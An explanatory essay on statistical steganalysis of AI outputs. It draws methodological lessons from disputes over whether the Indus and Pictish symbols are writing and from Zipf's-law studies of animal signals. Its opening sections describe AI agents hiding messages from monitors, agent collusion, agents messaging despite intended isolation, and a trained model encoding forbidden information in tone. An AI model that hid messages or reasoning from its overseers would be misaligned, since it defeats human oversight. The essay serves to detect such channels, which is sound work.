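# Statistical tests for whether AI outputs carry hidden communication

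## What would a test for hidden communication have to show?

Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking material so that nobody notices it. Encryption leaves the message in plain view but keeps outsiders from understanding it. Steganalysis tests material for a hidden message, without necessarily reading it. People have long used both steganography and steganalysis on letters and telegrams, and more recently on digital images and sound. In the last few years, researchers have applied both to language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of human writing to generate text piece by piece.

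A language model favours some words over their synonyms and repeats set phrases. Its activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word, also have patterns. Most of these patterns are by-products of training, and any that carry information to someone are hard to distinguish statistically from the rest.

The question matters because people supervise AI systems largely through their text. Models now run as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. These agents can collaborate with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one agent review another's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues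 (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that present oversight depends on properties that may not last, including that models reason in readable text and communicate with other systems in text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring through the chain of thought will get harder as models grow more capable. It relies on indirect evidence about how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how far they can control what their reasoning contains. Neither finding shows that a model has hidden a message in its text. However, agents do open communication channels that nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep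 apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over a few days in July 2026.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of hidden communication comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who published it in 1984. Two accomplices in widely separated cells may write to each other, but only through the warden's trustees and only if the warden can read everything in the letters. He allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery that one prisoner will take for the other's. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they need letters that look innocent to the warden but carry a hidden message to the other prisoner.

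Simmons called the hidden route a "subliminal channel". In his original case, messages carry extra bits that let the recipient check who wrote them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* reports that the prisoners can give up some of this checking capacity to send a covert message without affecting the open one, and that under quite reasonable conditions the warden will find it as hard to detect the covert channel as to break the underlying cryptographic algorithm.

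A sender hides a message that a receiver can use, while an overseer watches the channel. With AI systems, the sender is a model, and the receiver may be another model or the same model reading its own reasoning a moment later. The overseer may be a person or a monitoring model. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal treatment of such collusion between frontier models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) adds that agents have no fixed medium comparable to the prisoners' letters. A capable model can vary its wording, timing or tool use, and can switch between these while it runs.

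### Structure, dependence, use and secrecy

Discussions of hidden communication tend to treat four claims as one: that the output has structure beyond chance (structure), that the structure depends on some hidden variable (dependence), that a receiver acts on it (use), and that the overseer cannot read it (secrecy). Each claim needs its own evidence, and a small example is enough to show how they differ.

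Suppose a wholesaler's sales agent sends a buyer's agent one message a day. Each message gives a discount percentage and calls the discount either "large" or "big". The private fact is whether the wholesaler's warehouse is nearly full. A buyer who knew it was would bargain harder, so the wholesaler wants to keep this secret, and its staff read every message.

Over 100 days the agent writes "large" 80 times. A fair coin would almost never give such an uneven split, so the output has structure. But the agent may write "large" 80% of the time whatever the state of the warehouse, because the word is more common in the business prose it was trained on. The output would then have structure without depending on the state of the warehouse, and nobody could learn anything about the warehouse from it.

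Suppose instead that the agent nearly always writes "large" when the warehouse is full and "big" when it isn't. Anyone who knew this rule could usually tell from the message whether the warehouse was full, but there may be no person or program that knows it. Perhaps the agent's instructions on full days include a stock report with the phrase "large surplus", and the model repeats the word, while the buyer's agent looks only at the percentage. In that case, the wholesaler has a leak worth fixing, but no receiver is using it.

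The buyer's agent starts using the word choice when it bids lower after "large" than after "big" at the same percentage. In an old story about censorship, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The reply was the same kind of evidence, because it showed that the exact word mattered to the recipient.

A signal can carry information that the receiver uses without being hidden from others. The wholesaler's staff have the warehouse records, and a clerk who compared them with the messages would probably work out the rule within a couple of weeks. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its own summary alone. In their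 data, every English applicant was refused and every Welsh applicant got a loan. The training rewarded a negative tone for the English and a positive one for the Welsh, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, where the legitimate rule (income above expenses) would have given 70%, so the tone carried information and the model used it. But the base model, which had none of this training, did just as well from the same summaries, with both getting 88% of the decisions right in the comparison, because any capable reader can recognise a negative tone.

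Secrecy holds only if the overseer cannot recover the rule even with all the available records and tools. It therefore depends on who the overseer is, since a stronger monitoring model may decode what a weaker one cannot. Unreadable text is also not enough to show that there is a message. Anwar and colleagues point out that strange wording can come from harmless quirks of training, and that text with a hidden message can look entirely normal. The same caution applies to the private shorthand that some agents have developed.

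Of the four claims, the other three are worth checking even when a test finds no structure, because hidden communication can look random. Suppose the warehouse is full on a random half of the days and the agent follows its rule perfectly. The sequence of adjectives will then look exactly like a series of coin tosses. No statistic on the words alone will find anything, even though the adjectives depend entirely on whether the warehouse is full and the buyer may be profiting from them every day. Only a comparison with the warehouse records would reveal the dependence.

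None of the four claims involves intention, either. In the loan experiment it was the researchers' own reward that produced the signal.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy puts a number on structure. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol or message from a source. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives the usual formula:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

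Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. If the die is loaded so that a six comes up half the time and each other face one time in ten, the entropy falls to 2.16 bits. The agent that writes "large" four times in five has an entropy of 0.72 bits per adjective, compared with 1 bit if it chose evenly. We can tell from the lower figure that the agent has a preference, but not where the preference came from.

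Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about a symbol once the previous symbol is known. In English, the letter after a q is nearly always u, so little uncertainty remains. The same calculation works when the known variable is an outside fact, and it leads to mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the warehouse is full half the time, a buyer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is full. An adjective that always matches the warehouse's state removes the whole bit. One that matches it nine days in ten, whether the warehouse is full or not, removes 0.53 bits, and an unrelated one removes none.

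Mutual information is the natural measure of dependence, but the overseer can compute it only with the private fact, or at least a good guess at what that fact might be.

### Null models and p-values

A result can only be called "beyond chance" relative to a null model, which describes how the data would look if there were no hidden communication. The same data can be very unlikely under one null model and expected under another. If the null model is a fair coin, the probability of 80 or more uses of "large" in 100 messages is less than one in a billion, but if it is a writer who chooses "large" four times in five, 80 is the expected number.

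For hidden messages, the null model is usually the cover distribution, the probability distribution of the material when it carries no hidden message. Cachin treats the warden's task as deciding whether what he sees is innocent cover or cover containing a hidden message. If both have the same distribution, the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin acknowledges the weak point, that the assumed distribution may not fit real data. He notes that a message that looks like random bits is perfectly hidden among other random bits, but no warden would let prisoners send random bits to each other.

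This weakness is worse for the reasoning text of language models. Anwar and colleagues call constructing a cover distribution for such text circular, because collecting a sample of innocent reasoning requires already being able to tell which reasoning is innocent. Reasoning styles also vary so much between models that a sample from one may be a poor standard for another.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null model is true. Suppose the adjective matches the state of the warehouse in 9 of 10 messages, and the null model gives each match a probability of one half. The chance of 9 or more matches is 11 in 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.011. People often misread this as a 1.1% probability that the agent is innocent. If the overseer tried 1,000 such word pairs before finding this one, they should have expected about 11 to do as well by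 chance.

### False positive rate, recall and AUROC

A detector in regular use needs a record of how often it errs. Its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, so 10 flags among 1,000 innocent messages make a rate of 1%. Its recall is the share of cases of hidden communication that it flags, so catching 40 out of 50 makes a recall of 80%. Both figures are needed because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Cachin remarked that false accusations usually get less attention than missed messages, and that outside rules might require a warden never to accuse an innocent prisoner.

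Many detectors give a score and leave the threshold to the user. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank real cases above innocent ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If two real cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two innocent ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the real case scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75.

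A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. For example, a detector might score 10% of innocent messages above every message that carries hidden communication, and the other 90% below every one. Its AUROC would be 0.9, but it would catch nothing at any threshold with a false positive rate under 10%. A test of a monitor that reads millions of messages should therefore report recall at a very low false positive rate. Interpreting that recall also requires the base rate, which is the share of tested messages that carry hidden communication.

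### Patterns without a key

Few confirmed cases of hidden communication in AI outputs are available for testing a detector. Researchers studying ancient scripts and animal signals have faced the same problem. They had patterns but no key, and they argued over whether the patterns meant anything. Their disputes are useful here because in some of them the answer later became known.

Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece, without a bilingual text. Karl von Frisch worked out that the honeybee's waggle dance tells other bees the direction and distance of food. Because these answers are known, researchers can check which statistics would have pointed to them beforehand, and whether the same statistics also give positive results on material that carries no message. Other cases remain unsolved, most notably the Indus script. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really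 Been Cracked?* (2026) describes an AI-assisted reading that came into doubt when a critic used the same code to read a seal in Japanese.

The comparison is imperfect. An AI sender, unlike a Mycenaean clerk or a bee, might be trying to defeat a statistical test. But the overseer of an AI system can also run experiments that no reader of clay tablets could, such as rerunning the sender with the private fact changed, or giving the same message to a different receiver to see whether that receiver behaves differently.

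## Can statistics tell whether an undeciphered script is writing?

The Indus civilisation flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BCE in what is now eastern Pakistan and northwestern India. Archaeologists have found about 4,000 of its inscriptions, most of them on small stamp seals. The inscriptions use roughly 400 different signs and average about five signs each, with never more than 17 on one surface. Nobody has deciphered them, but for more than a century most scholars took them for writing, in the sense that the signs stood for the words or sounds of a spoken language.

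In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* that the Indus signs were religious or political symbols rather than writing. They thought the inscriptions were too short to carry language, and noted that signs rarely repeat within an inscription, whereas sounds and words recur constantly in speech. Archaeologists had found no pens, styluses or ink pots, and the signs had not become more cursive over 700 years of use. In *A Refutation of the Claimed Refutation* (2009), they added that none of the hundreds of known literate societies wrote long texts only on perishable materials.

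Both sides in the dispute that followed accepted that the signs have some order and probably meant something to their users. They disagreed about whether the signs recorded a language and whether a statistic computed from the signs alone could help decide that.

### Conditional entropy as evidence of language

Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, led the best-known statistical reply. In *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009) measured how freely one Indus sign follows another. They used conditional entropy, calculated over bigrams (pairs of neighbouring signs):

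H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of sign x, and p(y|x) is the probability that y follows x. The outer sum runs over every sign x and the inner sum over every sign y that could follow it. The conditional entropy is zero if each sign has only one possible successor. It reaches its maximum of log₂ 417, or 8.7 bits, if all 417 signs on their list are equally likely to follow any given sign. Language should fall between these limits, because grammar and spelling restrict what can come next but leave some choice.

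Rao and colleagues compared 1,548 lines of Indus text, containing about 7,000 signs, with Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit and English, treating English once as a sequence of letters and once as a sequence of words. They also compared the Indus text with human DNA, bacterial proteins, a Fortran program and two artificial sets of 200,000 signs each. The artificial sets were a random one, in which every sign was equally likely to follow every other, and a rigid one, in which every sign had one fixed successor.

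The Indus signs fell among the languages, closest to Sumerian and Old Tamil, and far from both artificial sets. DNA and proteins had higher values, and Fortran had a lower one. The article concluded that the results "increase the probability that the script represents language". Some readers took this as settling the question, and Physics Today (2009) ran the headline *Statistically speaking, Indus script is a language*.

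Farmer and his co-authors objected to the artificial sets. The article had presented one as a model of the Vinča signs of prehistoric southeastern Europe, which were supposedly unordered, and the other as a model of the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones called kudurrus, which were supposedly in rigid order. It called both sets artificial, but only its supplement explained how they were generated. Farmer and his co-authors pointed out that almost any human symbol system would fall between complete randomness and complete rigidity.

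Rao replied in *Rebuttal of Sproat, Farmer, et al.'s supposed "refutation"* (2010) that the artificial sets only marked the limits of what is possible, and that the conclusion rested on the real data. But the real nonlinguistic data were DNA and proteins, which are poor stand-ins for symbols carved on seals. The choice of unit also matters. DNA looks almost random when each of its four bases is treated as a unit, but Sproat later remarked that this is like analysing English as the ones and zeros of a computer file.

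An overseer who compared an AI agent's messages with random strings would face the same difficulty. Ordinary English is also far from random, so the messages would "fail" the test whether or not they hid anything. Hidden messages add another problem because, as Rao and colleagues noted, deliberately disguised text may need very different methods from a script that openly records language.

### Random draws that resemble language

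Within a week of the article's publication, critics showed that sequences with no grammar could produce a similar entropy curve. This can happen because unequal sign frequencies lower conditional entropy even when the order is random. Suppose a system has four signs with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each sign is drawn at random, independently of the one before. The conditional entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four signs were equally common.

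The linguist Mark Liberman made the first such simulation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated it in *That Word Does Not Exist In Any Language* (Shalizi, 2009), with each sign 7.5% rarer than the one ranked just above it. Sproat got a very good fit to the Indus curve from 400 signs drawn independently, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law, a steep fall from common to rare items that is found in languages and many other things. *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* (Sproat, 2010) describes this simulation and opened an exchange in the journal Computational Linguistics.

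Rao's side had a good reply to these simulations. When signs are independent, knowing the last one doesn't help predict the next, so the conditional entropy equals the plain entropy. In languages and in the Indus inscriptions, the conditional entropy is clearly lower.

Shalizi's second simulation, which predates Rao's rebuttal, produced correlated symbols. It used two separate vocabularies, with a 99% chance of staying in the same vocabulary from one symbol to the next. The current symbol therefore reveals the vocabulary in use and reduces the uncertainty about the next symbol by about 0.92 bits. Within each vocabulary, the symbols were still drawn independently. Rao's rebuttal describes the critics' examples as having no correlations between symbols, which is true of Liberman's and Sproat's but not of Shalizi's second simulation.

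Any source that stays with one subject for a while shows dependence between neighbouring items. Shalizi's example was the characters in randomly chosen comic books, who tend to appear with others from the same series. A language model that writes about shipping for a page and then about tax will also produce dependence between neighbouring words, even if the text carries no hidden message.

Shalizi reproduced the shape of the Indus results but did not try to match the numbers. His main complaint was that Rao and colleagues had shown only for two extreme cases that their test was severe, meaning that it would probably have come out negative if the signs were not writing.

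### A decision tree for the Pictish stones

Lee, Jonathan and Ziman (2010) made a bolder claim in *Pictish symbols revealed as a written language through application of Shannon entropy*. They proposed a method for telling whether any small set of symbols is writing or another kind of system, and applied it to the carved symbols of the Picts, who lived in Scotland between about 300 and 843 CE. The Picts left a few hundred stones with these symbols, usually one or two to a stone.

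With so few symbols, most possible pairs never occur, which makes plain conditional entropy unreliable. Lee and colleagues therefore combined it with counts of how many pairs the sample contains:

Ur = F₂ / log₂(Nd/Nu)

Cr = Nd/Nu + 7 × Sd/Td

F₂ is the conditional entropy, Nu is the number of different symbols, and Nd is the number of different pairs. Td is the total number of pairs, counting repeats, and Sd is the number of pairs that occur exactly once. The same pairs recur often in coats of arms and Morse code, so both tend to have a low Cr.

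The two measures feed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. If Cr is at least 4.89, the tree classes the symbols as writing. It then uses Ur to classify them as letters (below 1.09), syllables (from 1.09 up to 1.37) or words (1.37 or above). If Cr is below 4.89, the test is inconclusive, because some repetitive writing also falls in that range. The tree sorted 99.1% of the known texts correctly. The Pictish symbols had a Cr between 5.6 and 6.2, and Lee and colleagues concluded that they were writing, probably with one symbol per word.

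The 99.1% figure depends on which known texts were used. Of the more than 400 samples, the only ones that did not record language were heraldry. Lee and colleagues also compared the Pictish symbols with random texts, but only ones in which every symbol was equally likely.

Sproat tried the tree on two other cases. He transcribed 545 symbols from the boundary stones, which experts know to be emblems of gods, not writing. Nd/Nu was 5.58 and Sd/Td was 0.35, so Cr was 5.58 + 7 × 0.35, or about 8.0, and the tree classed the symbols as writing with one symbol per word. He also tested 75 "texts" made by repeatedly throwing seven dice, and the tree classed them as a syllabic script, with a Cr of 12.64 and a Ur of 1.18.

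Lee and colleagues responded with a permutation test, which compares a statistic with its values after shuffling the data. Sproat's *Reply to Rao et al. and Lee et al.* (2010) reports that for 80% of their writing samples, and for the Pictish symbols, conditional entropy was lower than in every shuffled version. Sproat agreed that this test would distinguish the dice from writing. It would still not distinguish writing from an ordered emblem system, because shuffling destroys the order in both.

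They also accepted the result for the boundary stones, arguing that some scholars count any conventional system of informative marks as writing. Sproat replied that this made the claim trivial, since nobody had doubted that the Pictish symbols conveyed something.

### A test on real symbol systems

Much of the argument so far had relied on artificial data, because nobody had assembled real nonlinguistic systems in machine-readable form. Sproat (2014) collected seven such systems in *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems*: Vinča signs, Pictish symbols, the deity symbols from boundary stones, totem poles, the painted stars on Pennsylvania German barns, rows of five-day weather icons, and Asian emoticons. He compared them with 14 corpora of writing, from Sumerian and Linear B to English and Tamil, with Korean counted twice because he coded it both by syllable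 and by letter. He also included a small set of Indus inscriptions from bar-shaped seals.

Sproat first repeated the conditional entropy analysis. As in the 2009 article, he calculated it for the most common signs, then for larger and larger sets, which gave a curve for each system. The curves for writing and for other systems overlapped throughout. Chinese had the lowest entropy, and the boundary stones, which Rao had expected to lie near the rigid, low-entropy extreme, had the highest. The small sample of boundary stones explains some of this, since cutting down an Arabic corpus also raised its entropy, but the effect was modest. The Indus seals lay in the middle, among systems of both types.

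Sproat also generated a fake Indus corpus of 3,373 texts by drawing signs at random according to their real frequencies, which destroyed their original order. The fake corpus had higher entropy than most systems, but its entropy was still close to that of some genuine writing.

By then Rao had moved to block entropy, which measures the uncertainty of whole runs of signs:

H_N = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

The sum runs over every block b of N signs, for N from one to six. Rao argued that the random counterexamples would not match language over these longer blocks. Sproat applied the same estimation method to his own corpora and again found writing and nonlinguistic systems mixed together, with the fake Indus corpus just above some real scripts.

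Lee and colleagues' tree did no better. It recognised all 14 corpora of writing (100% recall), but it also classed six of the seven nonlinguistic systems as writing, a false positive rate of 86%. Whether the Pictish symbols are nonlinguistic is disputed, but without them the tree is still wrong on five of six. It classed the barn stars, which are purely decorative, as letters. For anyone looking for hidden messages, this mistake is more worrying than the one about the boundary stones, because it treats meaningless decoration as meaningful rather than confusing two kinds of meaning.

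One new measure worked better. Sproat calculated the share of repeated symbols that immediately follow the same symbol. In the text AABACDB, the second A, the third A and the second B are repeats. Only the second A immediately follows the same symbol, so the rate is 1/3. In writing, most repeats are spread out, as the letter e is in this sentence, whereas the same star often appears several times in a row on a barn.

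| Nonlinguistic system | Class given by Lee and colleagues' tree | Share of repeats that are adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Barn stars | letters | 0.86 |
| Weather icons | letters | 0.79 |
| Totem poles | words | 0.63 |
| Vinča signs | not writing | 0.59 |
| Pictish symbols | words | 0.26 |
| Asian emoticons | letters | 0.10 |
| Deity symbols on boundary stones | syllables | 0.099 |

Twelve of the 14 corpora of writing had rates of 0.055 or less. The other two were Egyptian, at 0.10, and Sumerian, at 0.67. The Indus seals, at 0.58, were among the nonlinguistic systems.

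Sproat then trained 100 new decision trees on all his measures, each using 16 of the 21 corpora chosen at random, and tested each tree on the other five. The trees were right 80% of the time on average, or on four of the five test corpora. Always answering "writing" would have been right 66% of the time, or on about 3.3 of the five. Of the 100 trees, 98 classed the Indus seals as nonlinguistic, but these results are not independent, because all the trees were trained on samples of the same 21 corpora.

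When tested individually, only two of his 12 measures, the repetition rate (p = 0.00052) and Cr (p = 0.0074), differed clearly between writing and the rest. Correcting for the 12 tests raised these p-values to 0.0062 and 0.089, so only the repetition rate stayed below his threshold of 0.01. The conditional entropy measure had an uncorrected p-value of 0.54, about what one would expect if it were unrelated to writing.

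### Text length

Both useful measures depended on text length. The repetition rate tended to be higher in shorter texts, where a symbol has little room to recur and, when it does, the two occurrences are more likely to be neighbours. Its correlation with average text length was −0.49. Cr changes with length because the method adds a marker at the start and end of every text, and pairs that include a marker make up more of the total in short texts. Its correlation with average text length was 0.39, or 0.71 without Amharic, an outlier.

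Sproat's nonlinguistic texts were shorter on average than his samples of writing, so a measure could separate the two groups by length alone. Text length is then a confounder, an innocent factor that produces the pattern a test is meant to detect. For example, Sumerian is certainly writing, but Sproat's source divided it into short pieces, and 92 of the 100 trees classed it as nonlinguistic.

To check how much of the result was due to length, Sproat cut every text to its first six symbols and recalculated the repetition rate. This rate still separated the corpora somewhat, as the nine with the lowest rates were all writing. But when he trained the trees with this version, the 85 trees that classed the Indus seals as nonlinguistic had an average accuracy of 63%, and the other 15 averaged 36%. Both are below the 66% accuracy of always answering "writing". The statistical case against Indus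 writing is therefore much weaker than the vote of 98 to 2 suggests.

A detector for covert signalling could fail in the same way if its examples of colluding agents came from long conversations and its innocent examples from short ones.

Sproat argues that the length of the inscriptions is itself relevant evidence. Sentences have no fixed upper limit, so a true script should eventually yield some long texts, and 700 years of short ones look suspicious. In his rebuttal, Rao points to the long South Asian tradition of writing on cotton, palm leaves and bark, which would not have survived in the Indus valley. The inscriptions would also be short in any script if most of them named an owner or a consignment of goods, as Rao's side believes. It could help to compare the Indus seals with seals and labels in known scripts, and with emblems of similar length, but Sproat's collection was not built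 for that.

### How much is a resemblance worth?

In *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, their main contribution to the 2010 exchange, Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010) say that only a decipherment could prove that the signs are writing. They had never offered the script's similarity to language in entropy as proof, and they present it as one piece of inductive evidence among several. They also point out that the inscriptions run in lines and in a consistent direction, and that signs take small added marks, as letters take accents. The sign frequencies follow the curve usual for languages, and some signs appear mostly at the beginning or end of a text. People used the signs on many kinds of object and arranged them differently abroad. Rao and colleagues think it would be highly unusual for a nonlinguistic system to have all these properties together.

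They compare the entropy result to a glimpse of stripes in a dim jungle. The animal could be a zebra, but the stripes still make a tiger more likely. They do not calculate how much the Indus result should raise confidence that the script is writing, but refer readers to a blog post by Rahul Siddharthan for an estimate.

The argument is easier to check in the form of odds:

odds of writing after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | writing) / P(evidence | not writing)

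The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of writing by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. In their formula, Rao and colleagues wrote out only the numerator, the probability of these properties in a language. Sproat replied that they had never shown it to be larger than the denominator, the probability of the same properties in something that isn't language. Stripes are good evidence of a tiger because we already know that most jungle animals have none. If antelopes and elephants were striped too, seeing stripes would be much weaker evidence.

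How strongly conditional entropy supports the claim that a script is writing depends almost entirely on the null model. If the only alternatives to writing were the random and rigid sets, the likelihood ratio would be very large, since neither could produce the value found for the Indus signs. Against Sproat's seven real non-linguistic symbol systems, the ratio is close to 1. Seven systems are too few to rule out a small difference, so the Indus signs' resemblance to writing may still be some evidence that they are writing, but nobody has shown that it is.

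In Sproat's results, Lee and colleagues' tree classed all 14 corpora of writing as writing, but it also classed six of seven nonlinguistic systems as writing. The likelihood ratio for a "writing" result is therefore 1 divided by 6/7, or about 1.17. Someone who thought a script had a 50% chance of being writing should raise that to 54% if the tree classes it as writing. Without the Pictish symbols, the ratio is 1.2 and the new figure is 55%.

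The other properties need the same check. Sproat checked a similar list against the boundary stones. Their symbols are often arranged in lines with a direction, with the more important gods first. Some symbols are joined together, their frequencies follow the usual curve, and certain symbols tend to appear in certain positions. The symbols also appear on other objects, such as a necklace in a royal relief. So a system that is certainly not writing can combine most of these traits. Some of the traits also overlap. Having signs that nearly always open or close a text is enough to lower the conditional entropy, so treating fixed positions and low entropy as separate support counts part of the evidence twice.

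Rao and colleagues fairly object to comparisons with weather icons and emoticons, which a Bronze Age city would not have used in place of writing. They cite the archaeologist Massimo Vidale, who described ten nonlinguistic systems from Central and South Asia of about the same period as the Indus signs. These systems had an average of only 44 different signs, and either showed little regularity in where signs appeared or repeated the same ones constantly. If such systems were the realistic alternatives, the likelihood ratio would be higher. Sproat replied that a rich civilisation could have had a rich set of emblems, and that nobody had put Vidale's systems into a form suitable for statistics. The boundary stones are harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because Rao and colleagues chose that example themselves.

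Rao's group built a statistical model of sign order from inscriptions found in the Indus region and applied it to four texts found abroad. The model assigned these texts much lower probabilities than it assigned to 50 texts from the region that were not used to build it. Rao and colleagues suggest that the signs abroad may have recorded another language or subject. This test relates the signs to an outside fact, the place where people used them, so it bears on dependence as well as structure. But four texts are very few, and traders abroad might also have rearranged signs that were emblems rather than writing.

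The two sides did not reach agreement. Rao, Lee and colleagues (2015), who had carried out the Indus and Pictish studies, replied jointly in the journal Language with *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems*. They said that Sproat's 2014 article misrepresented their methods and rested on a misunderstanding of their approach. Reading their results as inductive evidence answers the charge that they claimed proof, but it does not supply the missing half of the likelihood ratio. It is also hard to reconcile with the title of Lee and colleagues' earlier paper, in which the Pictish symbols are "revealed as a written language".

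### A scorecard from 2026

In the most recent attempt, *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, Nair (2026) turned each main objection from the 2004 article into a number: the average length of a text, the number of phrases that recur in different texts, the share of signs that occur only once, and how strongly signs are concentrated in certain positions. Nair then wrote two programs as null models, one imitating heraldic emblems and the other administrative codes. Each program produced 100 artificial corpora, and Nair counted an Indus value as different if it fell outside the middle 95% of the values from those corpora.

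The Indus inscriptions differed from the heraldic model on all four measures and from the administrative model on two. About 33% of Indus signs occur only once, compared with 44% in the administrative model, and Indus signs are less tied to fixed positions. The inscriptions matched the administrative model in text length and in the number of repeated phrases, except for the longest ones. None of seven real nonlinguistic systems matched the Indus inscriptions on every measure either.

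Nair also ran a permutation test, shuffling the signs within each inscription 1,000 times. The real conditional entropy was 3.23 bits, while the shuffled versions averaged 4.61 bits and were all above the real value. The order of the signs is therefore not random. But the boundary stones had a conditional entropy of 3.05 bits, and the nonlinguistic systems as a group ranged from 1.33 to 5.05 bits. Nair accepts that the result does not show that the signs record language.

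The scorecard is an improvement because it requires sceptics to describe and test a specific alternative. But its results are hard to interpret because Nair did not test it on any known script. If Sumerian labels or Linear B lists also failed to match the two models, the Indus result would not be evidence for writing over some third kind of emblem system. The models also missed some of the targets Nair set for them. Both were meant to match the average length of the Indus texts, 4.42 signs, but the heraldic model produced texts averaging 4.01 signs, and the scorecard counted the shortfall as a difference between the Indus signs and heraldry.

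Researchers disagree even about which of the comparison systems are linguistic. Nair counts proto-cuneiform, the notation on early Mesopotamian administrative tablets, as nonlinguistic, but Rao's rebuttal lists it among systems that are "by all accounts linguistic".

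## Do language-like patterns in animal signals show that they carry meaning?

Biologists can count animal calls, as Rao and Sproat counted Indus signs. Because the callers and listeners are alive, biologists can also note who was nearby and what happened next, or play a recorded call to another animal and watch what it does. Most claims that an animal's signals are "like language" come from counting, but observation and playback give better evidence that a call means something to a listener.

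### Zipf's law and random typing

Rank the words of a text by how often they occur, with the commonest first. Zipf's law, which the linguist George Zipf made famous, relates a word's frequency f to its rank r:

f(r) ∝ 1 / r^α, with α close to 1

If α is 1, the second word occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth word a tenth as often. A graph of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes is a straight line with a slope of −α. Zipf thought the law came from a conflict between the needs of speakers and those of listeners. If he was right, finding the law in an animal's calls would suggest that the animal faces the same conflict and is therefore communicating.

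In 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that someone hitting keys at random would produce nearly the same law. Suppose a keyboard has 26 letters and a space bar, each key has a probability of 1/27, and we ignore double spaces. To produce a particular word of L letters, the typist must hit L particular keys and then the space bar. Each extra letter therefore makes a word 27 times rarer. There are 26^L different words of L letters, so each extra letter also puts words about 26 times further down the ranking. Whenever the rank grows by a factor of 26, the frequency falls by a factor of 27:

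f(r) ∝ 1 / r^(log 27 / log 26), where log 27 / log 26 ≈ 1.01

The slope is about −1.01, although the typed text carries no meaning. Short words are also the most common, as in English.

The resemblance is looser than you would expect from the exponent. The 26 one-letter words are equally common, each making up 1 word in 702. The 676 two-letter words each make up 1 in 18,954, so the graph falls in steps rather than along a smooth line. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compared ten English texts, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*, with random texts of the same length. Some of the random texts had the same letter frequencies as the real text, which smooths the steps.

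Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg compared real texts with random ones on the number of different words, the average rank, and the spread of the ranks. In every comparison, the real text was at least 36 standard deviations from the random average. A difference that large has a probability below 1 in 1,000, whatever the shape of the distribution. Most of the random texts had far too many different words, because random typing doesn't draw on a vocabulary. They acknowledge that they tried only some settings and that others might fit better.

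Their result shows that English differs from random typing in its details. But both have a slope near −1, so the slope itself isn't good evidence of communication. Earthquake magnitudes, solar flares and city populations also follow the law, and the computational linguist Richard Futrell says in Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* that "there are a million different things that can give rise to Zipf's law".

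### Dolphin whistles

In 1999 Brenda McCowan, Sean Hanser and Laurance Doyle sorted the whistles of bottlenose dolphins into types and found that the number of times each type occurred roughly followed Zipf's law. Suzuki, Buck and Tyack (2005), in *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis*, responded with a version of random typing that uses a die. Rolls of one to five are letters and a six is a space, so the rolls 1221452621515215 give one word, 1221452, and the start of another. Miller's reasoning gives an exponent of log 6 / log 5, or about 1.11. Since die rolls can also produce a slope near −1, such a slope is not enough to show that dolphin whistles come from a more elaborate process.

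McCowan's group replied the same year in *The appropriate use of Zipf's law in animal communication studies* (McCowan, Doyle and colleagues, 2005). According to *Shannon entropy as a robust estimator of Zipf's Law* (Kershenbaum, Demartsev and colleagues), the group proposed that a slope of −1 could indicate language-like communication. Kershenbaum and colleagues find the reverse argument much stronger. A slope far from −1 means that the signals are either very repetitive or close to random, and neither suits a language. The law can therefore be used to rule out candidates, but passing the test is weak evidence of language because many sources that aren't language also pass.

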